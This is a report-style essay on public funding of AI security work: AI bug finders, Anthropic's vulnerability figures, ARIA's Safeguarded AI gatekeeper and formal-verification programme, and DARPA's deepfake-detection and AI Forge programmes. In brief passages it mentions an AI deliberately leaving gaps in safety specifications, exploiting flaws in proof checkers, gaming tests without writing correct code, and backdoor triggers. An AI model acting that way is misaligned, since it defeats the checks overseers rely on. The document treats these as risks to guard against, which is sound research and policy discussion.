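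*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. Stanislav Fort, who wrote it, is chief scientist at AISLE, a company that sells a system for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave only the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open. All eight models found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The models did worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One open model explained it fully, but most of the others missed essential steps, and one classed the code as robust.

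These models were shown only the relevant code, which made the bugs much easier to find. In a real search, a system must first find the right function in a codebase that may have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges this and argues that a good harness can narrow the search.

False alarms are a bigger problem. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort says that validation, which is part of what AISLE sells, has to catch such errors.

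Even a much lower error rate would overwhelm a maintainer with false reports. If a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain flaws, a model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 510 reports, 98% of them false. Scanning widely with cheap models therefore makes sense only if the false alarms are easy to filter out. For some kinds of flaw, an input that crashes the program can confirm that a report is real, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's ability to produce such proof is one reason for its low rate of false alarms.

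AISLE's record is better evidence than these small tests. Since mid-2025 its system has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, and Fort reports that its best results came from models that Anthropic did not make. This supports the claim that a good harness can find many vulnerabilities with several different models, though AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

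Less evidence supports training a model specifically for security. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models from IBM Research with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. On a test of matching vulnerabilities and bug tickets to the right type of weakness, the largest came first and the smallest second, ahead of the frontier models. This narrow sorting task is much easier to specialise in than searching a large program for unknown flaws. Another advantage of small models is that organisations with secret data can run them on their own computers.

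Meanwhile, general-purpose models have kept improving. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether they can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The tests measure attack, but much of the skill involved is also useful for defence. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations, neither of which had active defences. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the easier simulation and 3 of 10 at the harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the easier one.

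AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest was a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

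The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

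Other tests gave similar results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development that Mythos Preview had led in May. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the model scored 100% on short challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not break into fully hardened targets.

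OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users in September, five months after Anthropic announced a restricted model that was worse at building exploits. A government that spent two years training its own bug-finding model would have to beat competitors improving that quickly.

### From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic has also been using its own models to search open-source software for flaws. Six outside security firms check many of the findings before the company reports them to maintainers. The company publishes running totals that cover all its Claude models and flaws of every severity (Anthropic, 2026).

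| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all the candidates. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and only 1,862 after an outside firm had checked them. Thousands of findings that the firms had confirmed were therefore not among those 1,862. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step and attributes part of the backlog to limited capacity.

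The 94% confirmation rate is impressive but overstates the results. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic also prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 findings that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026) questioned other parts of the data in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 92% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51%. A maintainer therefore couldn't rely on Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first, even if Mythos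 Preview judges severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI concluded. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the figures from May fishy and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. The company withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has since corrected some of its totals, three of which fell in November after it removed duplicates.

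Between Garrity's count and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by about 11,800 and the number of patches by about 200. These figures are inexact, and many candidates will turn out to be trivial or duplicates, but the backlog is clearly growing quickly.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made quietly, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. The first reason is weaker now, because maintainers have had well over 90 days, the usual period before disclosure, to deal with the early reports.

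Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the difference is mostly because a company can tell its own programmers to fix something, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A better model alone would not remove that reliance on volunteers.

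An emergency in October 2026 showed how dangerous the gap between finding a flaw and fixing it can be. Researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026). The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had survived for years and could let an attacker take control of a server. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did.

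That head start was short. PHP's security team released emergency updates on 21 October, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws. Each website operator then had to install the update, and many took their sites offline while they prepared.

Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, cautions that the sites were shut down as a precaution, which does not show that attackers had broken into them. It also describes AI helping to turn the flaws into working attacks and to test the fixes. Five days after the updates, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported another serious flaw, this time without an emergency patch.

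PHP's maintainers wrote and released their patches under intense public attention. A lone volunteer maintaining a small library would struggle to do the same, and a stronger bug finder would only add to their list of bugs to fix.

### Which layers are scarce

Open-source software mainly lacks the capacity to validate and fix bugs, because both tasks still depend heavily on people who understand the code. The best models are scarce only temporarily, as the five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra suggests. Harnesses are already plentiful. The AIxCC finalists published theirs, Anthropic shares its own with qualifying security teams, and the network-equipment company Cisco has published a specification for building a similar system.

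Private money has gone mostly to finding bugs. Fort notes that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Defenders can also use the credits to check findings and write patches, but not to pay a maintainer's salary. The AIxCC bonus round came closer to filling that gap.

Specialised engineering can still make validation faster. If fuzzing a patched program for five minutes catches a bad patch, a reviewer doesn't have to read it. Tools that remove duplicates or check whether an attacker could reach a flaw would also save time, and their developers could connect them to each new model. Public money for a harness is easiest to justify when it pays for such checks or covers software that commercial tools handle badly, such as the binaries in medical devices.

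## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme: why ARIA cancelled its specialised model

Bug finders leave maintainers with a growing list of flaws to fix, while formal verification can prove that software is free of a whole class of flaws before anyone installs it. ARIA, Britain's civilian counterpart to DARPA, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that relies on formal verification. ARIA planned to spend £18 million of that on specialised machine learning, but cancelled the funding competition because it expected general-purpose models to gain most of the same abilities.

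ARIA gives each programme to a director, who writes its plan, known as a thesis, and can change it as the field develops. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), an ARIA call for proposals, the director runs the review of applications and chooses a set of projects that should work well together. Experts inside and outside the agency give their views, and the director must justify the choices internally before ARIA finalises them. Every programme is also supposed to have additionality from the start, meaning that its goal must be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

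### The 2024 plan

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from a weakness in how companies test AI. Testers ask a model a finite set of questions and count the unsafe answers. They can find problems this way, but if they find none, they have learned little about the questions they didn't ask.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of the system doing something unsafe would not exceed a fixed limit in any situation in a defined set, even if the set was infinite. For a power grid, the set might contain every plausible combination of weather, demand and equipment failure.

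Such a guarantee needs three things, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple named this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

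Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is fairly easy, as with a sudoku. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof while a small, simple program checks it. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof.

Balancing a power grid was one of Dalrymple's possible demonstrations. Suppose an operator wants an AI to decide, every few seconds, how much power to draw from batteries and gas plants. Engineers first write a world model, with AI help, that covers the power stations, the limits of each line, the charge in each battery, and how fast the grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. For anything uncertain, such as wind, the model contains a range instead of a single forecast. The engineers then write a specification, which might require that the chance of the frequency leaving the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz in any hour stay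 below one in 10,000. Other people audit the model and the specification.

One evening, demand rises and the AI proposes draining a large battery instead of starting a gas plant. Before the command goes out, the verifier must prove that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to safety, even if the largest power station failed. With the battery nearly empty, that might not be possible. If the proof fails or takes too long, the system ignores the proposal and switches to the backup controller, which the previous check showed could recover the grid. If the proof succeeds, the command goes out and the verifier checks the AI's next proposal in the same way.

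Dalrymple also considered proving the AI controller safe once, before anyone switches it on. That would avoid having to finish a proof every few seconds, but it requires a neural network simple enough to prove things about.

Both versions protect the grid only as far as the world model is accurate. If thousands of households install solar panels that the model leaves out, the grid can still fail even when every proof is valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted the system to compare incoming sensor data with the model and flag any mismatch.

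The programme's machine-learning strand was meant to adapt frontier models to write world models and specifications with human experts, adapt others to search for proofs, and train controllers simple enough to verify. It was also meant to develop ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks.

### The £18 million competition

ARIA published the budget in pieces. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for the proof platform and its user interfaces. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the first call for the machine-learning strand, set out a £1 million first phase and an £18 million second phase. The sums for applications come from a funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

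| Part of the programme | Planned sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proof platform and interfaces | £14.2 million | Continued, with a larger budget |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1 million | Paid for up to five teams to write full proposals |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18 million | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | Existing projects continued to their planned end |
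| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | Cancelled in 2026 in favour of cybersecurity |

These sums come to £47 million, which leaves £12 million of the £59 million for mathematical theory, social research and everything else.

The £18 million was for one organisation to do all the machine-learning work in 2026 and 2027. ARIA's second-phase call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excluded for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly, though either could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, strong protection against theft of the technology, and a board whose only mission was the public good. ARIA allowed up to 40 pages of answers about the organisation and up to 10 about the research.

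ARIA was strict about security because it thought the work could help people misuse AI as well as prevent accidents. It had also foreseen that general-purpose models might catch up. In one question, it asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking into account the progress AI would make without them.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, describes how the competition ended. Dalrymple told two colleagues, one of them ARIA's chief technology officer, that he probably would not select any team. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

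Dalrymple recalled that ARIA made the decision close to the application deadline. The published deadline was 1 October, so unless ARIA had extended it, the agency probably decided by September and explained the decision in November. Stopping then spared the reviewers some work, but the teams had already spent months on their proposals.

Dalrymple's main reason was how quickly general-purpose AI was improving. Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations for the last four or five models. He concluded that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon "come online" by default, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began.

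This argument about additionality is stronger for some of the strand's four jobs than for others. METR's chart tracked how well models do software research and development. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and mathematics, which should help with finding proofs and writing formal models. They have far less reason to train a grid controller that is easy to verify, or to help the public agree on acceptable risks. Dalrymple expected many of the abilities to arrive by default, but did not claim that all of them would.

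### Where the money went

Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, moved the £18 million to the programme's open-source proof tools.

The tools build on mathematical theory. ARIA's list of funded researchers, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. The projects are meant to produce a common language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes and chance.

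Other teams are building a database for AI agents that work on proofs in parallel. It would store a theorem only if a valid proof came with it, so agents could safely build on one another's results. Another group is designing ways for people to inspect specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann expects this to matter more as AI takes over the proving, because a proof checker can't catch errors in either.

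Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would also train their models with the tools. Ordinary tests cover a limited number of cases, so a model can learn to pass them without writing correct code. A proof has to cover every case, which makes cheating much harder. If the companies did this, a fairly small public programme could improve the general-purpose models it now depends on.

Ammann's second reason for the change was that, by 2026, she thought a timely international agreement on restricting AI had become less likely. The original plan was partly diplomatic, and Dalrymple had modelled an agreement between rival governments and companies to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. In his model, they would stick to it if the dangerous period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. Ammann turned instead to making society more resilient,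 whether or not anyone restricts AI.

The programme's updates page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA had also hoped companies might not make risky dual-use AI openly available. A successful grid demonstration would have shown them a safer way to sell access to it. But the companies began selling general access anyway, so the demonstration lost much of its purpose and ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications.

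The two reasons support different parts of the decision. ARIA does not need to train its own models if general-purpose ones can do the work, though a verified grid controller might still be valuable. If nobody will agree to use gatekeepers, the grid demonstration is less useful for diplomacy, but specialised proof-writing models might still help to secure software.

### HACMS, the precedent

ARIA's case for verified software relies heavily on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher had led the programme before she became ARIA's chief executive, which happened after the machine-learning competition ended. HACMS aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. The vehicles included a small drone and a Boeing helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot.

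The researchers rebuilt the most important software on board rather than verifying everything. They ran it on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). Mathematicians and engineers had already proved that seL4's code matched its specification, so a program in one compartment cannot interfere with another unless the system's designers have allowed it.

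DARPA then paid a red team, a group of friendly hackers, to attack the vehicles. On the helicopter, the team started with control of a compartment running unverified camera software. In six weeks, it could crash that compartment but could not break out to reach the flight controls.

This is good evidence that verification can stop skilled attackers on real equipment, at least when engineers choose carefully what to verify. It is weaker evidence that the method can protect most software. According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the largest project in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which had 4.9 million lines, would take more than 14,000 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because verification has tended to get harder as systems grow.

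ARIA is betting that AI will change this calculation. Its call cites a 2025 test in which off-the-shelf language models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. These results support Dalrymple's prediction about finding proofs, and models have improved since. Because the test supplied the specifications, the results are little evidence of how well models can write them.

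### The 2026 cybersecurity call

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million to find out whether AI can make formal verification practical for cyber defence. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build secure software and prove its most important properties. A separate red team would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. ARIA expected most blue teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle.

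A blue team spends six weeks of the cycle building and verifying a component. The red team can watch this work, then has one week to break in and must document any successful attack well enough for others to repeat it. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. If the models improve quickly, the next target can be harder.

ARIA wanted components that protect many other systems. Its suggested targets included a secure front end for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and software that decides which devices may join a private network. ARIA also invited proposals to verify proof checkers, because an AI searching for proofs might find and exploit a flaw in the checker.

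Teams own the software they write but must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. If a team has taken no steps to deploy or sell its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. This gives ARIA some control over whether the software is put to use. After DARPA's challenge, that depended largely on the teams' own efforts.

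Even a complete success would leave many attacks possible, because ARIA's argument covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit the behaviour of code. It excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical side channels, such as reading a secret from a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks.

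The red-team tests should give better evidence than a proof alone, because attackers can look for whatever the specification left out. But one red team must attack three to five systems in the same week, whereas the HACMS attackers had six weeks. Surviving the test is useful evidence that a component is secure, but a hostile government could spend far longer attacking it.

No results are public yet. ARIA planned to notify the first winners by 31 July and start work on 1 September. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a second round closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear on 30 November. In early December, ARIA still promised on the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the first round's winners "in the coming months".

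The published budgets are hard to reconcile. If the full £18 million went to tools and another £20 million to cybersecurity, £21 million of the original £59 million would remain. The platform, the first machine-learning phase and the first applications phase were supposed to cost £20.6 million, leaving £400,000 for 22 theory projects and all the social research. Some of the £18 million may have gone to the cybersecurity call, some areas may have cost less than planned, or ARIA may have added money without changing the headline figure.

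### Was the cancellation right?

The decision is hard to test directly because nobody will see what the £18 million team would have built. The blue teams offer the best indirect test. At seL4's rate, four people working for 15 months (five person-years) could verify about 1,700 lines of code. If a team of that size uses commercial models to verify tens of thousands of lines of similarly difficult code, and the result withstands the red team's attacks, ARIA will have strong evidence that it did not need its own model.

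The decision would look worse if the teams kept getting stuck on proofs that a modestly specialised model could finish. ARIA could test this cheaply by training an open model further on the programme's own proofs and comparing it with the commercial models. So far, the general trend supports Dalrymple's reasoning. About a year after he explained the cancellation, OpenAI's general-purpose models solved AISI's hardest network simulation.

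The same question about additionality applies to ARIA's new direction, because private investors are now funding AI-written proofs too. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes a company founded in early 2026 by researchers from Stanford and the National University of Singapore, among others. Its $70 million seed round was much larger than ARIA's whole cybersecurity call. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reports a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London company. ARIA's money is easiest to justify where these companies are less likely to invest, such as in shared mathematical theory, independent attacks and specifications that anyone can inspect.

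The biggest risk in relying on general-purpose models is that they may be bad at writing specifications. ARIA gives the example of private-network software, which should let only authorised devices connect and should cut off a device when an administrator withdraws permission. If a model included the first rule but omitted the second, another model could produce a valid proof that the software met the incomplete specification. The checker would accept the proof, and a stolen laptop would keep its access even after an administrator had withdrawn permission.

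People would have to catch such mistakes by reading the specifications, which could create a backlog like the one human review has created for bug reports. ARIA's inspection tools and red team should help, but the cancelled strand was the part of the programme meant to train models for this work. ARIA could still fund a specialised model later, since the proof tools would be useful with one, but it would have lost time. The first competition needed about nine months from its opening call to the planned start of research, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

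The damage would probably be greatest outside software. A verifier can examine all the code in a program, but a model of a power grid or a hospital contains claims about the physical world that may be wrong or out of date. Dalrymple designed the gatekeeper for these uses, and ARIA has postponed most of them while it focuses on cybersecurity.

Ammann also says it is an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A model pursuing its own aims could deliberately leave a gap in a specification, and a proof checker would not detect it.

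## DARPA research contracts, from deepfake detection to AI Forge

DARPA often hires several teams for the same problem and decides at set points which to keep, whereas ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition before choosing a team. Between 2016 and 2024, DARPA ran two multi-team programmes, Media Forensics (MediFor) and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), to build tools that detect faked images, video, audio and text. A newer programme, AI Forge, pays universities to study the weaknesses of AI systems. Its contracts are much shorter than those of the earlier programmes, and companies that make frontier models influence the research questions.

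### How a contract programme runs

A programme usually starts with its manager's idea. David Doermann, MediFor's first manager, was a University of Maryland researcher on a four-year appointment, according to his institute's notice *Integrating Science with Service* (UMIACS, 2018). If an idea looks too speculative for a full programme, the manager can first try a "seedling", which DARPA (2025) describes as a project of six to nine months that moves an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

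The manager then publishes a broad agency announcement, which sets out the problem and leaves bidders to propose the method. HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015) dates MediFor's announcement to September 2015, and a team led by Purdue University started work in May 2016. DARPA typically holds a proposers' day before the deadline. The agenda in Turek's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019) set aside 45 minutes for the programme manager to explain the plan and about an hour for bidders to have lunch and find partners. Bidders often send a short abstract before the full proposal, so that DARPA can discourage those with little chance. In DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), a general call for ideas, the deadlines for abstracts and full proposals were about a month apart.

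DARPA splits a large programme into technical areas and hires different organisations for each. *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools Under SemaFor* (Edwards, 2021) lists the main organisations for SemaFor. The software company Kitware, the research institute SRI International, Purdue and the University of California, Berkeley each led a team building detection tools. Lockheed Martin led work on a prototype system. PAR Government Systems, a defence contractor, handled data and evaluation.

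The four tool-building teams had overlapping jobs. When a bidder asked whether to offer a few specialised algorithms or a full set, DARPA (2019) replied that a strong proposal would cover every type of media and every task. Funding four teams for similar work lets the agency compare them on the same test and continue the programme if one fails.

DARPA usually writes the later phases of a programme into each contract as options. At the end of a phase, the programme manager uses the test results to decide which options to take up. If the agency hires four teams at $3 million each for the first phase and keeps the best two at the same price for the second, it spends $18 million instead of $24 million. It can drop the other two teams without proving that they broke their contracts. However, this gives teams a strong reason to prepare for the next test, even where that does little for the eventual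 users.

A fair comparison also needs an evaluator that is not competing, which in MediFor was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2019) explain in *2018 MediFor Challenge* that NIST defined the tasks, produced separate sets of media for development and evaluation, chose the metrics, built the scoring software and wrote the final report. It repeated this process every year. A team could therefore do well only if its tool worked on media the team had not chosen.

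### Three kinds of clue in a faked picture

DARPA started MediFor because it thought the contest between forgers and investigators "currently favors the image manipulator". The existing tools each looked for a few signs of tampering, and according to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, no platform could carry out a complete analysis automatically.

The programme sorted the signs into three groups, which GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* calls digital, physical and semantic integrity. A digital check examines the pixels, including the faint noise pattern each camera sensor leaves in its pictures. A physical check tests whether the scene could exist, so a shadow pointing towards the sun would fail. A semantic check compares the picture with other information, such as the weather on the day it was supposedly taken.

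The Purdue team worked on all three, with partners at six other universities in the United States and Italy. *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* (Delp, Tubaro and colleagues, 2022) describes one physical check that uses the electricity supply. Mains power in the United States alternates at about 60 hertz, but the exact frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change. Electric lights flicker in step with it, and a video camera records the flicker. Researchers at New York University ran devices that continuously logged the true frequency. An investigator can compare a video's flicker with such a log to work out when and on which grid the video was filmed, and a jump in the pattern suggests a cut. The method needs mains lighting and a long enough clip, but its advantage is that video generators are not designed to reproduce the right flicker.

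The team also adapted its methods to satellite images and to pictures in scientific papers. An analyst could upload a batch of PDFs and look for copied or altered figures. Some of the work was dual-use. The researchers in Milan studied how to remove the traces that link a photograph to a particular camera, which could protect whistleblowers but also help forgers avoid detection.

Each MediFor tool gave a picture or video an integrity score, and other software combined these scores into one, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. An analyst with thousands of items could start with those that scored lowest. DARPA also paid for models of how public figures, such as the President, move their heads and faces, so that software could compare a suspicious video with the real person's habits.

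### Detection, attribution and characterisation

SemaFor began in 2020 and covered more than detecting fakes. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* distinguishes three tasks. Detection determines whether software generated or altered a piece of media, attribution infers whether it came from a particular person or organisation, and characterisation assesses whether it was made or altered for a malicious purpose.

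If a video showed a bank's chief executive announcing that the bank had run out of money, a detection tool might find that the lips and the sound did not match. An attribution tool might compare the video with the bank's genuine announcements and indicate that the bank did not make it. Neither result would show whether the video was an attempt to start a bank run or a comedy sketch. To distinguish between them, a characterisation tool would have to use the caption, the account that posted the video and whatever else was circulating at the time.

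Characterisation is the hardest of the three, because a person's intentions cannot be read from the pixels. Mistakes there could also do the most political harm, since a government tool that labels satire as malicious would be worse than one that only labels a video as synthetic.

SemaFor's central idea was that media-generating software makes errors of meaning, such as giving a portrait one round earring and one square one. DARPA's *What is Semantic Forensics?* argues that purely statistical detectors go out of date and that forgers can fool them with little effort. Semantic checks are harder to defeat because a forger has to get every detail right to avoid being caught by a single error. This approach was sensible in 2019, but it depended on generators continuing to make such errors, and mismatched earrings have become much rarer.

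### What the programmes cost and left behind

Public figures on the cost are incomplete. In 2018, Futurism reported that DARPA had spent $68 million on digital forensics in two years. For SemaFor, DARPA told bidders that it would not disclose the funding for each technical area. DARPA awarded one contract, worth $4,849,836, to the company Systems & Technology Research in August 2020, but the award notice in SAM Daily (2024) appeared in December 2024, three months after the programme ended. These figures are not enough to work out what either programme cost in total, or what DARPA paid for each tool now in use.

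CSIAC, a defence department information centre, credits the two programmes with producing hundreds of analytics and methods. As SemaFor was ending, DARPA put many of the tools in an open-source catalogue and set up a series of public contests called AI FORCE. Researchers could enter a new task every four weeks, according to DARPA's *Challenge 3*, which dealt with synthetic videos of talking heads.

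The agency also looked for organisations to take over the work. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the product-safety organisation UL Research Institutes, which would run AI FORCE and award research grants. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that DARPA gave Aptima, which had worked on testing for SemaFor, a contract in the same year to turn the research into products. DARPA (2024) had already described workshops on commercial uses, in partnership with a major news outlet and a company that works with Hollywood.

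In 2024 the defence department's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, signed a two-year, $2.4 million contract with the AI company Hive to detect faked video, images and audio, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. The purchase suggests that eight years of government research had not given the department a detector that was ready to use. It doesn't prove that SemaFor's tools were bad, because DARPA had paid for research, while Hive was selling a finished product that it could keep up to date.

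It is also hard to tell how much Hive and its competitors benefited from MediFor. DARPA paid for data, tests and published methods when deepfakes were new and few customers would have bought a detector. Private companies could then build on that work without a contract or a licence fee. Much of what the early programme achieved would probably not have happened without public funding, but this effect is impossible to measure from sales.

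### Why a detector goes out of date

A detector learns from examples of fakes, so it is best at recognising fakes from the generators that produced those examples. A new generator may leave different traces or hardly any. Social media sites then compress and resize the file, which can destroy any traces.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with fakes that people had encountered in 2024. They ran leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images they had collected. The detectors' scores for area under the curve were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a near-perfect detector that loses half its score is about as accurate as a guess. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones that the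 researchers had retrained on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, got similar results in 2025. With researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, it tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector trained on celebrities' faces did noticeably worse on other people. Tools like MediFor's models of public figures may therefore protect only those figures.

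Both tests are more than a year old, and generators and detectors have improved since, so the exact figures will have changed. The finding that retraining helped is more lasting. Unlike a bug finder's harness, a detector needs somebody to collect new fakes and retrain it whenever an important generator appears.

Publishing a detector also helps forgers, who can run each attempt through it and keep the one that passes. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, told reporters during MediFor that a forger would always be able to make a convincing fake. If Farid is right, detectors can still catch careless forgers and make good fakes harder to produce, but only while someone maintains the detectors.

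DARPA is badly suited to keeping deepfake detection current, because its programmes end. Buyers can pay companies like Hive to update their detectors, so the case for public money is stronger for test material. Every seller has an incentive to advertise its results on fakes that its detector handles well. A standing public test like those NIST ran for MediFor, using recent fakes, would show customers which detectors still work.

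### AI Forge

DARPA runs AI Forge with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of university science, and the American safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's AI Action Plan had called for such a programme in July 2025. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the June report that guides applicants, lists 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

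- AI interpretability, which aims to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people
- AI control, which aims to make systems reliably carry out what people intend
- Adversarial robustness, which aims to keep systems working when somebody deliberately attacks them

Earlier programmes addressed attacks on AI. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) produced shared tools for testing defences, including APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs taken in public places of printed patterns that were designed to make image-recognition software detect objects that were not there. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ran TrojAI to find hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, tested their scanner on more than 4,000 of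 the programme's models and came top of its leaderboard. Those models were image classifiers, far smaller than the models that AI Forge is about.

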